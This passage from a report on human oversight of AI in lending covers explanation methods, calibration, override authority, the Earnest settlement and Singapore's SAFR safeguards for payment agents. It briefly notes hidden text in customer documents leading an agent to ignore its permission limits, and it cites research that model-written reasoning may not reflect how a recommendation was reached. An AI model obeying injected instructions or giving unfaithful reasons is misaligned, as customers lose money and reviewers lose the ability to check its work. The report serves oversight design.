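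LIME finds no effect if its copies differ from the original by less than €500 of income and 15 percentage points of credit use, because every copy also scores 540. With larger changes, it would find an effect. All three answers are correct, but a loan officer who sees only the zeros may conclude that neither income nor credit use mattered.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list more serious problems. Small changes in the data can produce a very different explanation, and an explanation can be plausible but misleading. There is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They suggest that banks may need several explanation methods for complex models, since people need explanations for different purposes.

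That makes sense for the team that tests a model before launch, which has time to find out why two methods disagree, but less sense for a loan officer with a customer in front of her. A bank should probably resolve the disagreement before showing her the results of one method, with a sentence on what the numbers mean.

### Does a 20% risk mean 20%?

A model's risk estimates are calibrated if about 20% of the applicants it gives a 20% risk of default do default, and likewise at other risk levels. A model can rank applicants well and still be badly calibrated. If it gives a 40% risk to applicants who default 20% of the time, and a 20% risk to those who default 10% of the time, it ranks the two groups correctly, but its estimates are twice the actual default rates.

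*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that shows how large the error in estimates of default risk can be. Tiwari trained the prototype's model on about 1.1 million loans from Lending Club, a US lender, and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. Across groups of loans with similar predictions, the gap between predicted and actual default rates averaged about 29 percentage points. Tiwari then adjusted the model's estimates with an S-shaped curve, which reduced the average gap to about 6 points without changing how the applicants ranked by risk. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 90% to 61%.

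Tiwari also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0. Lower is better. Calibration cut the score from 0.2157 to 0.1273. As Tiwari points out, this is only about 4% better than the 0.1327 that would result from giving every borrower the average default rate of 15.75%. The model does have some ability to rank borrowers. Given a random borrower who defaulted and a random one who repaid, it assigns the defaulter the higher risk about 71% of the time.

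Calibration can also go out of date. In Tiwari's data, 23.1% of the loans from 2017 defaulted but only 15.8% of those from 2018. A model calibrated to the 2017 loans would have overstated the risk for the 2018 loans. An output should therefore give the date of the last calibration check along with the percentage.

A model that is well calibrated overall can still be wrong about applicants with faulty data. Suppose 50 applicants in 1,000 have a missing income, and the model overstates their risk by 10 percentage points. If its predictions for everyone else are accurate, the average predicted risk is only half a percentage point too high, which is easy to miss. A bank should check calibration separately for applicants whose missing data the software filled in.

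### What CredWise gives a reviewer

CredWise collects its evidence in a package for the employee who makes the decision. The package contains:

- the calibrated risk, a predicted class (default or no default) and a risk level;
- information about the model and its prediction;
- the facts that raised or lowered the risk most, according to SHAP;
- passages from the bank's lending policy and relevant figures from its database;
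- a structured summary.

The package keeps the model's results, the policy passages and the database figures separate, so a reviewer can see which part came from the model and won't mistake a sentence in the summary for a rule in the lending policy. The policy passages don't change the risk estimate.

The labels are less helpful. CredWise labels an applicant a "predicted default" if the risk is 23% or more, and "medium risk" if it is from 15% to just under 30%. An applicant with a 25% risk therefore gets both labels, although three in four such applicants should repay. In the 2018 test, only 26% of the 22,091 borrowers labelled predicted defaults actually defaulted. A loan officer who saw "predicted default" without the percentage would probably expect a much higher default rate.

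For a reviewer who has to catch data faults, the package's bigger weakness is that Tiwari's list has no field for missing or estimated values and none for the age of the data. One of the model's 18 inputs records whether anyone verified the applicant's income, and the system could always display this useful fact about data quality.

Tiwari tested the parts of CredWise separately. On 28 test questions about the lending policy, the best search method ranked the right section first 26 times and second twice. But he checked the complete package on only one applicant, to confirm that all the parts were there. The paper reports no test with human reviewers, so it offers no evidence that the package improves decisions.

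### Reasons written by a generative model

A generative AI system can write its own explanation, which is often fluent. If an analyst asks why a draft credit paper recommends a loan, the system may answer that the company's debt is only 4.1 times its profit. The system generates this answer the same way as the rest of its text, by choosing likely next words, so the answer may not describe how it reached the recommendation, even though it sounds as if it does.

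Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this applies even to newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps may look like human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. This is their judgement as policy specialists, and they didn't run an experiment to test it. They also cite 2025 research by Ameisen and colleagues, whose method only partly traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku turns a prompt into an answer.

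A bank can test whether a reason the system gives affected its recommendation. Suppose the system recommends a loan and cites the company's low debt, which is 4.1 times its profit. Staff can copy the file, change the debt to 6 times profit, and run the system again. If it still recommends the loan, the low debt probably wasn't decisive. If the recommendation changes, the debt did matter, although the system may have left out other reasons. Staff can look for those by changing facts the explanation doesn't mention, such as the company's region. They should run each version several times, because the output can vary.

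This is too slow to do for every credit paper, but a testing team could do it on a sample. For the paper she is reviewing, the analyst should treat the stated reason as a claim about the company. She can check in the accounts whether debt is 4.1 times profit, whatever produced the recommendation.

### When people could see inside the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations help people notice when a model is wrong, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The experiments are old, but the model was a simple formula that anyone could follow, so this is where transparency should have been most likely to help.

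In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments from eight facts about each one. Some also saw a model's prediction and its formula, which used either two of the facts or all eight. Others saw only the prediction, and a further group had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true prices, then estimated twelve more.

Ten of those twelve apartments were ordinary. The last was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Anyone who saw the formula could have worked out why the prediction was wrong.

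People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. With the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula did worse, staying closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw no formula.

The second experiment scaled the prices down to typical US levels, and 750 new participants behaved in much the same way. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. This time, those who saw the formula corrected the mistake about as well as the others.

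The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants were told in a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula corrected the model less when there was no message. The message improved estimates and essentially eliminated the difference between people who saw the formula and those who didn't.

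In the first two experiments, people with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one, though less accurately than the model alone. But for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced, people with a model did worse than people without one.

The participants were laypeople, and an experienced loan officer might notice an odd file sooner. But her task is harder in one respect, because the participants had the number of bathrooms on their screens, while she can't see an income that the bank never recorded. If people overlook a visible fact while they read an explanation, a bank can't expect an explanation to reveal a missing one.

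The formula did help the researchers themselves, who used it to predict which apartments the model would get wrong and note that this would have been harder without it. Explanations could help a bank's model testers in the same way, even if the same details hinder a loan officer.

### Warnings about unusual cases

The red message worked because somebody already knew which apartments were unusual. A bank needs software to find such cases, and that software must check combinations of facts as well as each fact separately. One bedroom is normal and three bathrooms are possible, but an apartment with both is unusual. Similarly, a parent on leave may have a long work history, a good repayment record and a low current income. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such cases.

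Stable explanations don't show that a model still suits the people who apply. In the tests of CredWise, the ranking of the most important inputs was almost identical in 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996. Yet over the same period, borrowers' credit use moved much further from the training data. Tiwari measured this with the population stability index, which is 0 if two sets of data have the same distribution and rises as they diverge. The index went from 0.10 to 0.33. A monitoring team would see that shift, but a loan officer would need a warning on the individual file.

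Warnings could become less effective if there are too many. Participants in the apartment experiment saw a message for only two of eight apartments, and both were unusual. The experiment doesn't show what happens if a bank flags every third file and most of the flagged files turn out to be fine.

### Explanations in loan decisions

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested explanations of a model's loan predictions. They trained the model on Lending Club loans from 2015 and asked 732 people, recruited online, to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 loans and earned more for accurate answers. In a parallel experiment, 1,156 people judged whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release.

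Everyone in the loan experiment saw seven facts about each loan, the same seven that the model used. The researchers divided participants into six groups:

- One group worked without the model.
- One saw the model's prediction.
- One saw the prediction and a list of the facts that had raised or lowered the risk.
- One started with the model's prediction already filled in as the answer.
- One made its own estimate, then saw the prediction and could revise.
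- One saw the prediction and learned the true outcome after each loan.

Every group with a model, except the last, did reliably better than people working alone. People who saw explanations made better estimates, but so did people who saw only the prediction. The best results in both experiments came from people who made their own estimate first.

No version taught participants when to trust the model. In every group, they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the model's, and they didn't adjust their reliance on the model to its performance. An explanation shows a reader what influenced an output, but not whether the output is right.

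Participants had no information that the model lacked, whereas a real loan officer may know something the model doesn't, such as a severance agreement. Participants were also laypeople, and Green and Chen caution that their behaviour doesn't directly show what loan officers would do.

The researchers tested explanations partly to stop people from counting the same facts twice. Explanations could also help an anti-money-laundering analyst when the AI's risk score is based on the same payments he finds suspicious.

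### Labels on doubtful data

Researchers have also tested labels that show how reliable the data are. Chengalur-Smith and colleagues proposed them in 1999 for people who use data from unfamiliar sources. In a typical experiment, participants choose a rental property from a list. Some see a label showing that one type of information, such as commuting time, is unreliable. If the two groups choose differently, the researchers conclude that people used the label.

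Results on data quality labels conflict. *The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes* (Shanks, 2001) found that labels changed choices when people ruled out options one criterion at a time, but not when they added up the merits of each option. This may be because a doubtful commuting time matters a lot if it can eliminate a flat, but little if it is one of many items in a total. If so, labels should be most useful to a loan officer when a single field can turn a light red.

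Price and Shanks (2011), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process*, suspected that poor design had distorted earlier results. Participants had often seen only a word such as "reliability" and had to guess what it meant. The researchers therefore interviewed nine decision-makers at work about what they would find useful. They wanted a simple traffic light for accuracy, with an explanation of what it meant and how it was worked out. One said she wouldn't trust a label without that explanation.

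Price and Shanks still found no evidence that the better labels changed people's preferred choice. People took significantly longer to decide, and there were signs that they agreed with each other less. When other participants thought aloud as they decided, the labels made them think more early on, so they came up with options later.

Labels may still be useful despite these results. A careful person who allows for a doubtful commuting time will choose the same flat if it is still the best. The experiments measured whether choices changed, not whether people caught an error. They also gave participants no way to replace the doubtful figure, whereas a loan officer who sees that income is an estimate can ask for a payslip.

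*The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality* points out that data quality labels are generally expensive to produce and maintain, and are worthwhile only if people use them and decide differently as a result. According to Price and Shanks, earlier studies consistently found that people used labels less when the task was complex or they had little experience. A new loan officer with a complicated file may therefore be the most likely to ignore a warning about it.

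Recent field evidence from small-business lending also suggests that a reviewer's attention is limited. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* finds that loan officers added more to AI recommendations when they used soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into numbers. They added less when they faced cognitive constraints or when their own interests conflicted with the bank's. The paper examines the value of officers' judgement, not which explanation they should see, but its findings support an output that is quick to read and directs the officer to what she can find out from the borrower.

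### A notice for the missing income

For the applicant whose income is missing, the screen could show this:

> The score is 555 and the cut-off is 580. Income is missing, so the system used the average, €3,000. With a verified income of €4,250 or more, the score would reach 580. Credit use of 70% (credit bureau, 3 June) lowered the score by 45 points.

The notice puts the missing value before the reasons because that value could reverse the decision. It also tells the loan officer which question to ask and which answer could change the decision. It leaves out missing values that can't change the result. The full list of SHAP values can stay behind a button, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest for a model's inner workings. The customer may need a different explanation and may be legally entitled to one.

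The system could also ask the loan officer for her own view before it shows the score. Two of the experiments offer some support for this, although neither involved bank staff. The extra step takes time, so a bank might use it only for large loans or unusual files.

Before a bank adopts any of this, it should test the notice on its own employees. It could plant known faults in copies of old files and give some officers the short notice and others the usual screen. If it tested each version on about 100 planted faults, spread across many officers, it would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of faults caught. The test should also include correct files, so that the bank can count wrongful rejections.

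## Who may reject, correct or stop an AI output?

Suppose the loan officer reads the notice about the missing income, phones the applicant and gets a payslip for €4,500. She now knows the refusal is wrong, but whether he gets the loan depends on what the bank allows her to do next.

The loan officer might approve the loan despite the red light, but the applicant's file will still have no income, and the next system that reads it will make the same mistake. If someone corrects the record instead, his score rises to 585 and she has nothing to override. Neither step helps the next applicant whose income is missing, so someone also has to stop the software from filling gaps with averages.

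A bank therefore has four separate powers to hand out. Banks divide these jobs in different ways, and the table shows one reasonable arrangement.

| Power | Who should hold it | What they need to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | The reviewer, with a second person for large amounts | The facts of the case, the main reasons for the output and the limits of her authority | Until the decision takes effect |
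| Correct a record | The data owner, at the request of anyone who finds a fault | The original document and every system that holds a copy | Hours, if a decision is waiting |
| Pause a system | The business owner, or a duty manager at night | How many cases the fault may affect and what will replace the system | Minutes for payments, hours for loan scores |
| Change or retire a system | The business owner, once independent testers agree | Test results, past outcomes and the alternatives | Weeks or months |

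Staff who can reject an AI output should not also be able to change the data behind it. When a loan officer overrides a red light, anyone can later see that she disagreed with the software. If she could edit the applicant's income until the light turned green, the file would not show her disagreement. She should be able to send in the payslip and get a quick correction, but someone else should enter it.

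### One disputed alert

A money-laundering alert illustrates the other roles. A small bakery buys an oven from a Hungarian supplier for 900,000 forints, which is less than €3,000. The bank's payment system passes on the amount without the currency, so the monitoring system treats it as €900,000 and raises an alert with a very high risk score.

The analyst opens the original payment message, sees that the amount is in forints and closes the alert with a note. He has the authority to do this, and it takes him ten minutes. But unless someone fixes the fault, he will get a similar alert for the next payment in forints. The fault can also make payments look smaller than they are. A transfer of 100,000 Kuwaiti dinars is worth well over €200,000, but the system would read it as €100,000 and might not raise an alert.

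The data owner is the manager responsible for the quality of the payment records. She has to find and correct every payment record that lost its currency, including those that raised no alert. The analyst can't do this from his queue.

The business owner is the executive accountable for the process that uses the AI system, in this case the head of money-laundering monitoring. He decides whether to pause the system. Switching it off completely would leave the bank monitoring no payments, so he might instead have staff check foreign-currency payments by hand until the data owner repairs the feed.

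Independent validation is the job of a team that tests models but doesn't build them or depend on their results. The team should find out why the monitoring system accepted an amount without a currency, and test the repair on dinars as well as forints. The business owner will be under pressure to get the system running again, so the team needs the power to delay the restart.

Internal audit later checks whether the other three did their jobs, and whether an analyst had reported the same fault a year earlier and got no response. It reports to the board. Auditors shouldn't approve the repair, because they would then have to audit their own decision.

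In practice, the four roles often don't connect this well. A law firm's article on Mondaq says firms typically spread accountability for AI, and access to its data, across technology, operations, compliance and risk departments. It argues that this weakens people's sense of ownership and makes them less likely to step in when something feels wrong. The article offers no data on this, but with the bakery's alert, each of the four departments could conclude that the missing currency is another department's problem. The business owner should therefore keep the dispute open in his own name until the others have finished.

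### Authority that exists only on paper

In *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), Kandikatla and Radeljić describe authority as the independence to question and challenge AI outputs. Even if a bank's policy grants staff that independence, their daily working conditions can take it away.

Suppose a loan officer has eight hours to review 60 recommendations, or eight minutes each. She can accept one with a click, but an override requires a form and a manager's signature, which take another 20 minutes. Six overrides take two hours, leaving six minutes for each file. Because she only has to justify disagreeing, the easiest way to finish on time is to agree. A bank could reduce this imbalance by shortening the form and asking for a brief reason in a random sample of acceptances too.

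Targets can have a similar effect. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* describes a Chinese lender that put a large screen in its loan officers' meeting room to show everyone's progress in real time. Officers who approved more loans were likely to get a bigger bonus. When officers were behind their colleagues, their changes to the AI's recommendations earned the company less.

An officer also has to consider blame. If she overrides a red light and the borrower defaults, she is held responsible for the loss, but if she followed a green light, she can blame the software. If she turns away a good customer, there is rarely any evidence against her. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the term "moral crumple zone", from earlier research, for arrangements where the people next to an opaque system are blamed for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

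A bank can protect officers who override the AI by judging each override on what the officer knew at the time, and by reviewing many overrides together. Some sensible loans still default, and punishing an officer for one would teach her colleagues to follow the AI's output.

### What an override rate can't show

To check whether reviewers use their authority, managers often look first at how many AI outputs the reviewers override. This number is easy to collect but hard to interpret, as two hypothetical banks show.

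| Per 1,000 outputs | Good system, careful reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers override | 16 | 16 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers override | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 8 | 188 |

A high rate is just as ambiguous, because it could come from skilled reviewers correcting a poor system's mistakes or from stubborn reviewers rejecting a good system's sound outputs.

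To tell the two banks apart, someone has to take a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted and check them against an independent source, such as payslips from employers. In a sample of 100, the first bank would most likely find no errors, while the second would find about 19. A sudden change in the override rate can still be a useful warning. If it falls from 6% to 1% in the month after a bank raises its targets, a manager should ask why.

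### Lenders with more room to disagree

The best evidence that overrides can help comes from a randomized experiment in 2018, so we can infer little from it about today's AI models. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses on credit. The companies used a platform called Credit2B, where a neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit.

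At the end of November 2018, about half of the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. The platform asked them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The rest saw only the recommendation, and neither group knew about the experiment.

Before the slider was introduced, some lenders had to follow the recommendation strictly, and others needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Many also needed the platform's credit report to document each loan. The slider let lenders change the limit in that report, so they could disagree with the recommendation and still have the right document. The gap between recommended and actual credit then grew 18% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Both groups presumably knew the same amount about their customers, so the need for paperwork had probably kept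 some lenders from acting on their disagreement, although the emails promoting the slider may also have encouraged them to depart from the recommendation.

Lenders with the slider didn't lend more overall. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's. The researchers call these late payments defaults, but they counted bills up to 30 days overdue, which is much less serious than never paying.

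The improvement came mainly from private companies without a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. The slider had no detectable effect on payment for public companies or for private ones with social media. Discretion seems to have helped where the model had the least data, which fits the earlier argument that a reviewer contributes most when she has information the software lacks.

Customers whom many lenders were competing for paid later when lenders had the slider. But those lenders' total orders also grew 68% more than the control group's, so they may have accepted slower payment to win sales. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), describes the effects as more pronounced in competitive markets, and its abstract doesn't mention worse payment there. A bank that gives its officers discretion should tell them whether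 they may use it to win business.

The experiment has other limits. Actual credit already differed widely from the recommendation before the experiment began, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Trade credit usually carries no interest, and two months is a short time to judge a loan. One of the researchers also sat on the platform's advisory board.

### When the AI advised refusal

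Newer evidence from the Chinese lender is less favourable on average. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* covers 18,490 small-business loans that the lender approved in 2024. AI made every decision from 2021 until mid-2023, but a cap on interest rates meant the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough, and the AI refused so many that the company's growth suffered. The company then hired loan officers to make the final decisions. They read the AI's report and usually meet online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

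The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans that officers approved. The data leave out applications that officers refused, so this isn't an override rate. Officers lent about 162,000 yuan on average, while the AI recommended 127,000, and they charged 14.5% interest instead of the recommended 18.2%.

The researchers estimated what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' terms earned less, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. A minority of very bad decisions pulled down the officers' average. They did better than the AI on 52% of the loans, and the median difference was almost zero.

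Knowing when officers did well is more useful to a bank. The table compares how much they contributed to profit on loans with and without each condition.

| Condition | Difference, in percentage points of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| The officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.86 |
| The officer wrote a long comment | +0.52 |
| The officer approved the loan during peak hours | −0.24 |
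| The officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
| The officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.05 |
| The borrower had loans from other institutions | −1.39 |

These are correlations, so a long comment may be a sign of a strong case rather than the cause of a better decision. When officers approved loans that the AI would have refused, information about family support helped more and complicated finances hurt more.

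In July 2024, the company changed its evaluations of officers so that the default rate on loans they had approved over the previous 12 months counted as much as the number of approvals. Afterwards, family support and long comments were associated with larger gains, shared origins did less harm, and falling behind colleagues remained harmful. Complicated cases and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because officers were thinking harder about each loan. If so, a bank that rewards careful decisions also has to give officers time to make them.

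The estimate of the AI's profit is uncertain because it assumes that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher interest rates and repaid in the same proportion. Some surely wouldn't have, so the estimate could be too high. The study also can't measure how much profit officers lost by refusing good applicants whom the AI would have accepted.

### Which disagreements help?

Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, describes another field experiment with loan officers in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was very accurate, so following it was usually right. The gains came from the few cases in which officers corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

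Officers did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons contradicted each other. A hypothetical explanation might list 30 years of steady employment as a strength and an income of zero as a weakness. Officers who saw the algorithm's main reasons didn't disagree with it much more often than those who didn't see them, but they chose better cases to disagree on. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who defaulted.

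Lu gives no sample size or effect sizes in the interview, so the interview can't outweigh the apartment experiments, in which seeing the model's formula made people worse at catching its mistake. The two findings may be compatible, because the formula in those experiments was consistent and the problem lay in the apartment, whereas a contradiction in the stated reasons gives the officer something specific to investigate.

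Banks often send complicated cases to people, but a randomized experiment in US car lending suggests that this can be a mistake. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment didn't test people who review an algorithm's advice, but its results are consistent with the Chinese finding that officers did worse when borrowers had other loans.

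A case can be hard because it has many numbers to weigh or because an important fact is missing. Software is probably better at weighing the numbers, while a person can ask for the missing fact. The couple with the severance agreement had simple finances and one missing fact, so a bank that sent only complex files to staff would not have sent theirs.

Human review doesn't reliably remove discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system.

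The Commission has described the results in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one, and that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it. These accounts can both be true if people rarely followed either system, but they must have followed some of the advice, because the fair system made a difference. On either account, participants did not identify and reject the biased advice, which a bank would need its staff to do.

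### Earnest: discretion without a record

Earnest, a US student lender, had a written rule about overrides but allegedly didn't follow it. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how the lender handled exceptions to its models' recommendations on whether to lend and at what interest rate. Earnest's policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception, but in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override both recommendations themselves. They had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them.

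The underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no guidance on how to weigh them against each other. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score called for a higher rate. A single adjustment could move an applicant across the approval threshold, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Internal messages show that underwriters were sometimes unsure what to decide and discussed each other's biases.

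Without records, Earnest could not reliably tell which overrides were good. Bad overrides may also have affected later decisions. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate decisions from its earlier refinancing business, which had relied on arbitrary human choices. An inconsistent override can thus become a fault in the training data and reach the next reviewer as the software's recommendation.

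Earnest's staff also had trouble recording why they refused an applicant. They had to pick a reason from a drop-down menu, and when the real one was missing, they chose another. Sometimes a model refused an applicant without generating a specific reason, and an employee had to work out why without being able to see how the model decided.

Besides the overrides, the Attorney General objected to a variable that penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often, and to the automatic refusal of applicants without at least a green card. The $2.5 million therefore can't be attributed to poor override rules alone.

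The settlement allows overrides to continue, but Earnest has to put controls on them, train the underwriters who make them, review their decisions every year and keep records for at least four years. It also has to appoint a team to oversee its algorithms and let any employee report concerns about bias to that team without repercussions. A credible employee complaint can trigger extra testing of a model.

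But the settlement doesn't specify who may override what, and it doesn't expressly give the new team the power to pause a model, so Earnest has to decide both. Another lender could start by recording the AI output, the final decision, the reason, the evidence and the reviewer's name for every override. The reason needs a free-text field, or staff will again pick the closest menu entry.

### When the AI can act by itself

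At all these lenders, someone could object between the recommendation and the decision. An AI agent can act before anyone has that chance. If it has already paid €50,000 into the wrong account, for example, an employee can no longer reject the payment.

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a proposal with financial institutions and technology companies called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the agent is working. SAFR places checkpoints between every decision an agent makes and its execution, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that the framework covers what an agent may do, how the bank assesses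 an action before it happens, and which records the bank keeps. The law firm stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals among the tasks such agents might do. Suppose a bank lets an agent pay out approved loans. The following limits are illustrative and don't come from SAFR.

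| Payment the agent proposes | What happens |
|---|---|
| €8,000 to the account in the signed contract | The agent pays and the bank records it |
| €60,000 to the account in the signed contract | The payment waits for an employee's approval |
| €8,000 to an account the customer changed yesterday | The payment waits and the fraud team investigates |
| Any amount without a signed contract | The bank's software blocks it, and no reviewer can approve it |

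Separate software has to enforce these permission limits. If they appear only in the agent's instructions, the agent may misread them, or hidden text in a customer's document may lead it to ignore them. The bank also needs to limit the total paid per customer and per day, because ten payments of €8,000 to one account would each pass the first rule.

At an approval point, the employee needs the signed contract itself, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. IMDA, Singapore's authority for information and media technology, warns in its framework that automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents grow more capable. It advises organisations to define the important checkpoints in an agent's work and to make clear who is responsible for what.

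Approval points also need enough people. If the agent proposes 2,000 payments a day and 10% need approval, staff have 200 decisions to make. One employee working eight hours would have 2.4 minutes for each. If she needs six minutes to read the contract and compare the account, the work takes 20 hours a day and requires two and a half employees. A bank that assigns only one will get a growing queue or careless approvals. FinTech Global's *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that SAFR is based on the premise that agents work too fast for hands-on oversight to be practical.

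Wei You Pan, who works for the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank should choose its checkpoints by whether it can name the risk each one controls. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. A technology vendor has an interest in fewer human checks, but his test is sensible. For example, the approval for payments over €10,000 limits the size of a single loss, while a second approval by someone who reads the same summary would control very little risk. He accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for accountability even if people rarely intervene there. A low number of interventions is as ambiguous as a low override rate.

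Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or knowledge. It needs a named person, a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. For loan payments, the rule should be to hold the money, because the bank can apologise for a delay but may never recover a payment to a fraudster. If an agent has proposed blocking a stolen card, doing nothing is more dangerous than acting, so that case needs a different rule.

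The employee on duty should also be able to stop the agent altogether, without first proving that something is wrong. A short, unnecessary pause delays some payments, but a faulty agent can keep sending money while managers discuss the problem. The stop has to cut the agent's access to the payment system, because the agent could misinterpret a written instruction to stop.

Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it, and the business owner should do it only after the validation team has tested the repair. A sudden stop can also create data faults. If the agent had marked a loan as paid out but not yet sent the money, the customer's file will be wrong. Before anyone restarts the agent, staff have to compare the loan records with the payments that left the bank.

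## What training do reviewers need, and does it work?

The employee on duty may stop a payment agent without proving that anything is wrong, but she still has to notice a reason to stop it. Reviewers of loans, alerts and credit papers also have to notice problems, so they need to know which errors are typical in their own bank's data and what to do about them.

| Task | Loan officer | Money-laundering analyst | Credit analyst |
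|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a typical data fault | A missing income that the software replaced with the average | An amount without its currency | A figure in thousands that the draft treats as euros |
| Read the notices | Work out whether the missing income could reverse the result | See which payments the risk score is based on | See which version of the accounts the draft used |
| Consult an independent source | A payslip from the employer | The original payment message | The signed accounts |
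| Record a reason | "Payslip shows €4,500, system used €3,000" | "Amount is in forints, not euros" | "Note 14 is in thousands, so debt is €12 million" |
| Escalate | Ask the data owner to correct the record | Report that other foreign payments may be affected | Tell the document team that its software dropped a heading |

Recognising a fault is probably the hardest of these to teach. According to research cited in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), people who know a rule seldom notice, unless prompted, that a new case calls for it. An analyst who learned to check for a missing currency from a payment in forints may not think to check a payment in dinars, so his practice cases should vary.

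A reviewer also has to know which facts the software has. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments on predicting demand. Balakrishnan and colleagues found in them that people tend to mix their own estimate with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Suppose a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 10% and the software puts it at 30%. If she always averages the two, she gets 20%. That is too high if she based her estimate on a severance agreement the software never received, and it may be too low if she has only read the same file as the software.

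Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced this habit. But the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues suggests that this knowledge isn't enough, so an officer probably also needs practice judging how much a missing fact matters.

Managers need to know how to interpret override rates and how to sample the outputs that staff accepted. They also decide how many files each person gets. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a manageable caseload alongside training and appropriate qualifications. Directors don't have to read SHAP values, but they should be able to ask how many errors the bank's reviewers catch in tests and whether staff could do the work by hand if a system stopped.

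Some managers may also need to see their own results. In an experiment that the special issue's editors describe, 754 managers could leave hiring decisions to an algorithm. The share who left decisions to the algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when they received feedback on how well they had hired.

### A general course in AI

A general AI course teaches employees how language models work, how to write instructions for them and why they produce false information. This knowledge is useful, and EU law has provisions on such AI literacy. But a loan officer won't learn from the course that her bank's form has no field for severance pay.

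Good recent evidence on general training comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

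Doctors given correct AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

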